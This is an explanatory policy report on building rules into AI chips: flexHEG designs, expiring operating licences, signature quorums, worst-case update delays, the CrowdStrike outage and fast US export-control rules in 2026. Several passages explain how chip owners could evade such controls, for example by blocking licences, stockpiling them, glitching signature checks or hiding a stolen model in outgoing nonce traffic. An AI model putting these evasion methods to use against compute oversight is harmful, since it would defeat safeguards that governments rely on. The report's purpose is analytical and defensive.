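# How rules on AI chips and computing power could be changed quickly, and who controls the changes

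## Who sets the rules for AI chips, and how a chip could enforce them

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. Governments regulate it today mainly by deciding who may buy the most advanced chips. Researchers have proposed building some of the rules into the chips, so that a chip would block a forbidden computation or produce proof that its owner had not run one. Such a rule could in principle change as fast as a software update reaches a device. That speed would help in an emergency, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever can send the update. No known AI chip enforces rules set jointly by several states. The idea exists so far in published designs and in parts of existing products.

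### Why chips are a point of control

Training data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy easily, while chips are harder to copy or hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make compute practical to govern. It is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because sellers can refuse to supply chips; and quantifiable, because engineers can count the floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model.

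Few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of firms could therefore put a new security feature into nearly every new AI chip, but chips already in use would not have it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research institute Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it identified housed only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

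### A law, a licence and a ruleset

Rules about compute take three forms, and each changes in its own way.

Laws such as the US export controls on AI chips apply to companies. Another example is the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The chip itself does nothing to enforce these laws, and a smuggled chip computes just as well as a legal one. Ansari notes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own compute figures. For a quick change in the law to work, an official must have the legal power to make it, and companies must then obey.

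An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission for a chip to run, and a chip without one stops or slows down. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, was planning a bill to keep AI chips from booting unless they held a proper licence under export controls. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme in which a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. The chip checks only whether its licence is valid, not what its owner is computing, and the issuer can refuse to renew the licence for reasons unrelated to the computation.

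With a ruleset, the chip itself examines the computation. A ruleset might block any training run above a certain number of FLOP unless the developer has built a standard safety test into it. The owner doesn't need permission for ordinary work and doesn't have to reveal it to anyone outside. Changing the rule means changing software inside the device, so the people who can authorise the new software effectively set the rule.

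These forms are easy to combine. A law can require companies to use chips with rulesets, and a ruleset can require a licence for very large training runs without restricting anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include off-switches on chips, four include on-chip verification, and three include licences in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware.

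### The flexHEG design

The fullest proposal for a chip that checks a ruleset is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist, devised the original concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report on it, published in April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes three main parts. The AI chip does the computing, as it does now. A guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor with a published design, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both, along with the chip's memory.

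*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls a component on the AI chip's main data path an interlock. If nothing can enter the chip except through the interlock, the guarantee processor can block work as well as observe it, and its readings do not depend on the AI chip behaving as its maker claims. This requires extra work on every byte that passes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's chips, would take about 3% of the computing power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and that encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%.

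One chip reveals little about a large training run, because thousands of chips share the work and each appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors would pass signed receipts to one another. Suppose chips A, B and C contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to an intermediate result. The receipts add up to X + Y + Z. When training ends, a guarantee processor can certify that the model took fewer than L FLOP without revealing the exact figure. A rule that caps training at L FLOP could use the same running total.

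Sensors in the enclosure would detect attempts to break in. The device would then wipe its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims, and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that does this separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A hostile update could still block the chip but not destroy it. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they found the cost per device hard to estimate.

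### How a device recognises an authorised update

The scheme depends on digital signatures, because a guarantee processor that accepted any update would be worthless. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file *m*, the signer's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash, *H(m)*, and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Any device that holds the public key can then check *s* against *m*. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that file. Changing even one character of *m* changes the hash, so the check fails. With a sound signature scheme, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not hide the file's contents.

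Ordinary phones, laptops and AI chips already use signed firmware. The maker fixes its public key in the hardware, and whenever the device starts, Secure Boot checks the maker's signature on the firmware and refuses to run anything else. Rollback protection keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects firmware whose number is not higher, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old version with a known hole. Neither feature is perfect. Petrie and Aarne describe how attackers can make a bad signature pass by disturbing a chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check.

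Under Secure Boot, one company holds the private key and decides what the device will run. A flexHEG device would use the same signature mathematics but check against a longer list of keys. In their August 2024 interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed that the processor should install new firmware only when a k-of-n quorum has signed it, meaning any k of n authorised parties.

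### The requirements for changing the rules

A short memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two conditions for the technology. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. And decision-makers should be able to change the rules as freely as possible without new hardware. The memo sketched four layers to meet these conditions:

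- a secure processor that decides whether a computation complies;
- inputs that inform the decision, such as an interlock and a protected clock;
- tamper detection with a means of self-disablement;
- a power source that keeps the protections working when someone unplugs the machine.

Dalrymple (2025) gave a fuller list of requirements in *flexHEG*, a talk of 8 February 2025. No authority should be able to use the device to read the owner's data or corrupt the owner's computations, whatever updates arrive later. The device should also work with no outgoing connection, receiving new rules through a one-way link called a data diode. The authority should be able to prevent certain computations from running, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. But it should have to disclose the policies under which it does this, and it should have no secret way to shut an owner down. Dalrymple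 also wanted signature hardware that would withstand quantum computers, since the chips might still be in use when such computers can break older signature schemes.

The rest of the list is about change, and it is the more unusual part.

- The device should accept new policies very quickly, "like every 10 minutes maybe", so that the mechanism can serve in an emergency response to an AI catastrophe.
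- The rules for updating should themselves be open to updates. Control could then begin with one state or a few and pass to many without a new batch of hardware.
- A quorum should be able to change the quorum.
- An update should be able to narrow the set of possible future policies for good, so that the approvers can credibly promise never to restrict certain things.

It is hard to change the rules on chips within ten minutes and also have a group of governments approve each change. Petrie and colleagues gave three months as an example of how often a chip might have to install an update, and every ten minutes is about 13,000 times as often. One question is how fast a new rule can reach every chip, including chips that are offline or whose owners do not want it. Another is whose signatures should be enough to approve a rule, and how many, because a group of governments that can decide anything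 in ten minutes is either small or has handed the decision to someone else.

A group that can rewrite its own membership might expel the members who disagree with it. A group that cannot do so may never admit a country that becomes important later. And a permanent limit on future policies would protect people from the approvers' worst ideas while also preventing the approvers from correcting a bad limit, so somebody has to decide what should lie beyond the group's reach. (Whether engineers can build such a limit at all is uncertain.)

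### Verifying and enforcing

In the original concept, the device enforces the ruleset by blocking computations that break it. The 2025 reports widened the definition to include devices that only verify. These devices provide trustworthy evidence of what their owners have run, and people decide whether and how to respond.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, gave several reasons for retreating from the original. A chip cannot observe intent, and a search for software vulnerabilities looks the same whether the owner means to fix them or exploit them. Many safety properties of AI models are not defined precisely enough to build an automatic check that a clever owner could not cheat. The original also required everyone to trust nearly flawless hardware before widespread use could justify that trust. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need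 a register of who owns which chips and where they are, so perfect privacy would be impossible. Governments might also see a binding international ruleset as infringing their sovereignty.

Verification and enforcement need different hardware. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, because inspectors can find those signs and act. Enforcement requires a device that disables itself before an attacker gets through, because otherwise the owner could open the enclosure and escape the guarantee about future use.

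The two kinds of device also differ in how a rule change would work. A device that only verifies has no ruleset for outsiders to alter. Governments that wanted stricter limits overnight would have to announce them and ask for new evidence, and a state that refused would keep its computing power and face whatever response the others chose. A device that enforces would stop running the forbidden work. The emergency use that Dalrymple had in mind therefore depends on enforcement, which he and his co-authors later judged the hardest part to achieve. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set an enforced ruleset, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. An owner could also set rules on its own chips that it cannot remove for a fixed period.

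### The state of the hardware in late 2026

Chips already have several of the features they would need to enforce rules. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture, Secure Boot, counters that tally FLOP, and a protected environment that can produce a signed statement of how the device is configured. The counters are poorly suited to enforcement, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. The protected environments, or enclaves, are stronger. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a company that rents out computers could spy on a customer's work or secretly run a different program only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. This is a good guarantee for a business customer, but it would do much less to reassure a government that regards the manufacturer's home country as a rival.

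No public demonstration of the complete flexHEG system is known, although the August 2024 memo forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, nearly a year ago. Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept then in progress, made from off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit and not intended to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and placed both flexHEG and hardware off-switches in the "requires R&D" tier, for plausible designs that lack working prototypes. Cryptographic control by several parties over training runs was rated lower, as "speculative", with basic questions still open, such as what happens when a signatory does not respond. Ansari took the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed and counted only public work, so a chipmaker could be further along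 in private.

Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the hardware into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, both stages would be complete between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Firmware changes and add-on components would be quicker but would give weaker protection. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a 2025 essay by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposed a three-year public programme of about $30 million to develop the technology far enough for industry to take over. The essay puts verification first and treats enforcement as optional.

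US legislators are working on a narrower rule about the location of chips. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require companies to build location verification into AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The draft allows for facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself.

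Whether the last of these is practical was disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had told him privately that the company could do it, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. On 9 December 2026 the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on course to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

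Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), and Nvidia has given no start date. If the 100,000 GPUs in that title are the chips the tool now covers, they make up about one in 200 of the frontier AI chips in Epoch's count.

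Neither step lets anyone turn a chip off. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves measures such as throttling to a later study. If the final text keeps these provisions, US officials will be able to learn that a chip is in the wrong country, but the chip will keep working there.

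## Getting a new rule onto every chip quickly

A signed order can't reliably stop a chip in the wrong hands, because the owner decides what information reaches the chip and can block any stop signal, as Petrie and colleagues point out. Unplugging a network cable may be enough. An owner can also avoid a stricter ruleset by not installing it.

Cooperative owners might install a new ruleset within minutes. In an emergency, the owners who matter most are the ones who would rather not. The update delay is therefore the time from the start of an incident until no chip can still run under the old rules, even if its owner wants to keep them. (An owner who physically breaks the chip's protections is a separate problem.)

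### Permission that runs out

Because an owner could block a message telling a chip to stop, the chip can instead be designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. An operating licence does this because it expires, and an owner who cuts the chip off from the outside world also prevents it from receiving a new licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares this to a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when the operator lets go. Petrie argues that such a switch is necessary because no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations.

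The idea predates the flexHEG reports. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, credits it to two groups that published in January 2024, one led by Onni Aarne for the Center for a New American Security and the other by Gabriel Kulp at RAND. At the time, it was called offline licensing. Both groups surveyed a range of possible mechanisms, and Petrie then worked out the simplest version in detail, as firmware that existing chips might be able to run.

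A licence in that design is a small signed file with three entries: the chip it belongs to, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for a licence with a higher serial number than any it has used. If it finds none, it stays halted. A regulator who discovered a dangerous capability could delay everyone's next licence.

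An attacker can defeat a firmware check at a single point. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits inside the chip. Each circuit performs an essential operation, such as routing data, and stops when its own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary logic beside them. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

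Devices that only verify do not need expiry. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are good enough for these devices, because the evidence shows which set of rules the device was applying.

### From a licence to a new ruleset

A plain licence can only turn a chip on or let it turn off. To force a change of rules, Petrie and Aarne would add a minimum version number to each licence. Suppose a chip is running version 7 of the ruleset when an incident begins, and the approvers decide on a stricter version 8.

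1. The approvers sign version 8 and publish it through any channel they like.
2. From then on, the licence issuer writes "minimum version 8" into every new licence.
3. A chip on version 7 that receives one of these licences compares the two numbers and blocks further work until its owner installs version 8.
4. After the installation, the chip raises the version number in its secure memory, and rollback protection makes it reject version 7 permanently.
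5. If the owner withholds both the new licence and the update, the chip carries on until its old licence expires. Then it locks down, or drops to a baseline ruleset if the design includes one.

The minimum version number also closes a gap in rollback protection, which compares new firmware only with the version number stored on the chip. Petrie (2024) warns that a flawed release can stay usable indefinitely on chips that last updated before it came out. If a chip stopped at version 5, it will still accept a faulty version 6 even after the maker has fixed the fault in version 7. A licence that requires at least version 7 prevents this.

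Rollback protection can make matters worse when nothing forces an update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a state that quietly delays installing a stricter ruleset until its rivals have installed it. The rivals cannot return to the old ruleset, so only the late state can break the new rules. Expiry limits that advantage to one update lifetime, but a lifetime of three months, for example, may still be a long time.

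Aarne and Petrie put the expiry date in the ruleset itself. This is simpler than a separate licence, but the approvers must then sign each renewal, whether it is a new ruleset or a lifetime extension. Governments could probably manage this four times a year. With much shorter lifetimes, the licence has to be a separate file that a machine can renew, so that the approvers deal only with changes to the rules.

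### How a chip recognises a current licence

A chip cannot use signatures to tell last year's licence from today's, because both signatures are genuine. It needs another method, and the choice of method affects both the update delay and the kind of connection the chip needs.

With a secure clock, the licence can state the exact time it expires, so an owner gains nothing by saving it for later. The clock has to keep time when the power is off and resist the owner's attempts to slow or reset it. AI chips probably contain several clocks already, and Petrie suggests comparing them to detect tampering.

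A cycle counter is easier, because every AI chip can count its own cycles, but it measures work rather than time. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could secretly leave a chip unused to save up its allowance, and Petrie's 2024 paper raises the related problem of owners stockpiling licences for when the issuer stops granting them. An owner who had saved a week's worth of licences could run under the old rules for a week, a year after everyone else had changed. A counter alone therefore can't guarantee that the old rules end by a given date. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring signed evidence that a chip had used up its previous licences before they granted more.

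The chip also has to record which licences it has used, in memory that nobody can rewrite. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If each licence uses up one bit, 100 bits would last almost two years with weekly licences and less than 17 hours with ten-minute ones.

The main version of Petrie's 2025 design needs neither the clock nor the memory because it relies on a nonce, a random number used only once. Each security circuit generates a 128-bit nonce and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so old licences don't work. The drawback is that the nonces must be sent outside the data centre. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. If every chip sent that much every ten minutes, a site with 100,000 chips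 would send out 144 gigabytes of random numbers a day. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a thief could hide an encrypted copy of a stolen AI model among them.

Dalrymple's proposed data diode would avoid this leak, because the chip would receive signed rulesets by broadcast and send nothing out. This arrangement needs a clock. If the chip used a cycle counter instead, the owner could record the broadcasts and play them back later, after the chip had been idle. Nonces would require the chip to send something out.

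Broadcasting also works better with one licence shared by all chips. Separate ten-minute licences for the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would require about 33,700 signatures a second, and the broadcast would have to carry them all. A shared licence needs only one signature every ten minutes, but it cannot exclude an individual smuggled chip unless it includes a list of exceptions.

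### The worst case

Let *D* be the time from the start of the incident until the approvers have signed the new ruleset and the issuer has stopped granting licences for the old one. Let *L* be the update lifetime. A reluctant owner can obtain one last old licence just before *D* has passed and use it to the end. The longest possible update delay, *U*, is therefore

*U* = *D* + *L*

The formula does not include the time needed to deliver the new ruleset. A slow network gives nobody extra time under the old rules, but it leaves law-abiding owners with idle chips until the new ruleset arrives. A clock that runs slow would lengthen the delay, as would licences that the owner already holds for later periods.

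| Decision and signing | Update lifetime | Worst-case update delay | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 days | 90 days and 1 hour | about 4 |
| 3 days | 10 minutes | 3 days and 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| 3 days | 1 day | 4 days | 365 |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 25 hours | 365 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 52,560 |

If a group decides on a new rule within an hour but its chips use 90-day licences, the rule can take up to 90 days and an hour to reach every chip. If the licences expire evenly over that period, about 99% of chips could still run under the old rules a day after the approvers sign the new ones. A group that takes three days to decide but uses ten-minute licences would finish about 30 times sooner.

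Speeding up the faster part of the process barely shortens the total time. The group with 90-day lifetimes would save only one hour out of 2,161 by deciding instantly. The group that needs three days to decide could switch from ten-minute to one-day licences, which would cut its renewals from 52,560 a year to 365 and raise its worst case only from just over three days to four. Dalrymple's ten-minute updates are therefore worthwhile only if a person or an automatic procedure can decide within minutes or hours.

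If the approvers keep long lifetimes in normal times, they may not be able to shorten them quickly in a crisis. Petrie and colleagues say that the interval would be programmable, so that it could be "tightened" when necessary. But tightening is itself an update, and a reluctant owner can ignore it until the current lifetime ends. Moving from 90 days to ten minutes could therefore take 90 days.

Aarne and Petrie would start with lifetimes of perhaps one month, so that bugs in the first versions could be fixed quickly. They would lengthen the lifetimes as the firmware became stable and shorten them again if AI development became very fast. This makes sense for routine maintenance, but for emergencies it relies on the approvers foreseeing the danger at least one long lifetime ahead.

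A quicker but cruder option would be for the issuer to stop renewing licences as soon as the incident began, before anyone had written a new ruleset. The old rules would then end one licence lifetime later, however long the debate took. With ten-minute licences, every chip would be idle within minutes and stay idle for the three days of discussion. Whoever ran the licence service could therefore stop the world's AI chips before the approvers had agreed to anything.

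### What a ten-minute lifetime costs

People cannot sign a licence every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, so a computer would have to do it automatically. Its private key would have to be online, where attackers could try to reach it at any hour. A thief with the key could keep issuing licences with the old minimum version number, and the old rules would never expire. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests keeping the keys in dedicated security hardware, requiring several parties to sign each licence with their own keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If several parties have to sign, however, the required number of signing systems must be working every ten minutes.

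Losing the key would be just as serious. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no chip could ever receive another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup must also be guarded.

Network failures would be a more ordinary danger. With ten-minute licences, an outage of more than ten minutes would stop every chip, and a shorter one would stop those whose licences expired during it. Even a licence service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection or to send licences by satellite or on physical storage devices.

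Long licences only partly solve the problem. In both of Petrie's main designs, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. A power cut during a network outage could therefore leave a data centre idle even if its licences had days to run, unless the chips had spare licences in storage.

All of this would affect chips that run models for the public as well as chips that train new models. In discussing vetoes, Aarne and Petrie suggest treating chips for AI research differently from chips that run finished models. The same division would suit licence lifetimes. Licences could last hours or minutes for large training clusters and weeks for chips that serve customers. This would help only if the devices could reliably prevent the chips with longer licences from being used for large training runs. If a finished model caused an incident, the chips that needed a new rule soonest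 would be the ones with the longer licences.

### Signing licences and rules in advance

One way to protect against outages is to let each chip store several licences, as Petrie's 2024 design does, so that it can keep running while its owner requests more. But this reserve counts towards the update delay. If an owner already holds licences for every ten-minute period of the coming month, the lifetime in the formula is one month. Each extra day of reserve adds a day to the longest possible delay.

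A local custodian could hold the reserve of licences and release them one at a time. The chips would then keep working if the long-distance network failed, and the custodian could stop releasing licences when an emergency began. But that person would work in or near the owner's data centre, and everyone else would have to trust the custodian to stop.

Approving *rulesets* in advance shortens the decision. In a quiet period, the approvers could agree on the normal ruleset and one or two stricter ones, and every chip could store them all. During an incident, the approvers would only have to choose one, and the next licence could carry their choice in a few bytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar. Changing a value in a parameter file, within a preset range, could require fewer signatures than changing the whole system. The approvers might, for example, let the cap on training runs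 vary between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

This saves the time it takes to write, negotiate and test a new ruleset. It does not shorten the wait for the current licence to run out, because an owner can ignore the choice until then. The approvers also have to guess what kind of emergency they will face. For example, a lower cap on training would do little about a dangerous model that already exists.

Stored rules also need updating. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt all training above a certain amount of compute, with offline licensing as one of its technical tools. They point out that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and want an expert panel to revise it regularly. An emergency ruleset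 stored on chips would need the same regular revision. Otherwise, a strict cap agreed on two years earlier might no longer stop the training runs that had worried its approvers.

### A fast update that went wrong

A system that can change the rules on every chip within minutes can also break them all just as quickly. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike showed how this can happen. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the machine.

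CrowdStrike updated its software in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New program code went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new attack methods went out faster, because attackers move quickly. The company released 10 to 12 of these content updates a day and sent each one to all customers at the same time, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

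CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new template for content updates introduced in February. The template defined 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch, partly because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. The first live updates also used a wildcard there. On 19 July an update put a specific condition in field 21. The company's automatic validator approved it because the validator was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines the program tried to read a value that was not there, and Windows crashed.

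CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then, more than 8 million Windows machines, or about 100,000 a minute, had received it and gone into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others needed a manual fix, according to TechRadar's *Perfect storm*. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

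The company has since added the missing checks and begun to release content updates in stages. A small test group receives each update first, and each larger group follows only after a waiting period in which nothing goes wrong. If the first group in July had contained 1% of the affected machines, and the company had noticed the crashes before going further, about 80,000 machines would have failed.

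Staging keeps the last group on the old version until the earlier stages finish, and each stage has to last long enough for somebody to notice a fault. If each of three stages took 78 minutes, as long as CrowdStrike needed to withdraw its update, staging would add almost four hours. The best case in the table, a one-hour decision with ten-minute lifetimes, would grow from 70 minutes to about five hours. A group that takes three days to decide would lose much less time, because it could test the draft ruleset on volunteers' chips while the debate continued.

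CrowdStrike also gave its customers more control over when and where they install content updates. Chip owners could not have that choice under an enforced ruleset, because those who wanted to keep the old rules would always ask to go last. The approvers would have to choose the order, and the choice would be political, because the first group would risk a crash and the last group would keep the old rules a few hours longer.

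Staging would also miss some mistakes. Crashes are easy to see, but if a faulty ruleset let forbidden training runs through, the chips would appear to work perfectly and the update would pass from one stage to the next. To catch such mistakes, the approvers would need people to try to break the new rules on test machines.

The July failure also suggests a risk with rulesets approved in advance. CrowdStrike's content updates only filled in fields that its tested program code had already defined, much as a parameter file for AI chips would only change values within an approved range. The company trusted this arrangement enough to skip a staged rollout, and an untried value crashed the machines. Before relying on a stored emergency ruleset, approvers would have to test it with the exact values they meant to use, preferably by switching it on for short drills on working chips.

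Repairing a bad ruleset could be harder than withdrawing a bad CrowdStrike update. CrowdStrike went back to the earlier content, but a chip with rollback protection rejects any version older than the one installed. The approvers would have to reissue the old rules under a higher version number, with a full set of signatures. If they needed three days to agree, the chips could be down for three days. They could sign the reissued rules in advance and store them securely, but a chip owner who obtained that copy could install it and escape the new rules.

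## Legal powers to change compute rules quickly

Even if chips renewed their licences every ten minutes, somebody would still need the legal power to order a change. The laws that give officials such powers today apply to companies, and most of these laws work slowly. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments, answers them in a final version and then waits at least 30 days before the rule applies. This process often takes more than a year. The US government used two of the available shortcuts on AI in 2026.

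### Three days from filing to force

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects public comments. Agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department doesn't have to show an emergency for export rules, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the normal procedure. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on that act in November 2026 for a rule on remote access to AI chips.

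The rule deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced US chips in other countries. Under it, a seller needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export law uses for chips. That is roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the dates, from which the later deadlines follow:

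- 16 November 2026: BIS files the rule for public inspection.
- 19 November: the rule is published and applies to new transactions.
- About 19 December: a conditional grace period ends for shipments that were already on their way.
- 19 January 2027: the period for public comments closes.
- 17 February: data centres that already served such customers need a licence to continue.

The change therefore took three days for new sales and will take 93 days for existing services. The 90-day grace period works much like a long update lifetime on a chip, because the old arrangement stays lawful until the period ends. After that, a chip with an expired licence would stop, whereas the chips in a data centre that misses the deadline will keep working. Under the rule, the data centre will instead "face future export restrictions", which should worry a company that plans to buy more American chips but matters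 less to one that has all it needs.

The three days also don't include the time needed to write the rule's 132 pages, which BIS did not do alone. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The agency that issues a rule can therefore be different from the people who decide what it contains, and the same could be true of whoever signs a ruleset for chips.

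Opponents have few ways to stop a rule like this. They can send comments, but the rule applies in the meantime. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but both are hard to prove. Congress could pass a law to overrule BIS, but the president could veto it.

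BIS routinely uses interim final rules to control chips. It introduced its broad controls on AI chips this way on 7 October 2022, followed by *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS can also loosen controls quickly. On 15 January 2026, it published a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, that relaxed its review of some chip exports to China.

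Sometimes BIS changes the rules in practice without changing the text. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies had to work out which parts still mattered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from 31 May 2026 in which BIS told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, because that requirement dated from 2023 and the enforcement pause did not cover it.

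Guidance is even faster than an interim final rule, since officials only have to publish their reading of an existing rule, but companies can dispute that reading. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's statements about earlier data centre deals "contestable". A ruleset on a chip would leave much less room for dispute, because the chip would either block a computation or allow it. Officials also could not quietly stop enforcing a rule without sending out an update.

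### An order to a single company

BIS can move faster still by notifying a single exporter that a particular product needs a licence for a particular destination. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the notice. Nvidia told investors that it received such a notice on 26 August 2022, covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The October rule extended the China restriction to the whole industry 42 days later.

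On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models instead of chips, forcing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export law formally restricts transfers to other countries and to foreign nationals. Those limits are hard to apply to a model that customers use over the internet, which may be why an export restriction could work as a withdrawal order.

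Anthropic was the obvious party to contest the decision. BIS regulations generally give a company 45 days to appeal an individual decision to the department's Under Secretary, and the decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, so it ended before the appeal period did. Courts usually take longer than that to rule, so in practice the department was the only body to review its own action.

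The episode also shows that the government can extend its use of an existing power without a new law. An executive order that same month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the outcome a licensing system in practice. The November rule later removed the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS kept the general power to write a new one.

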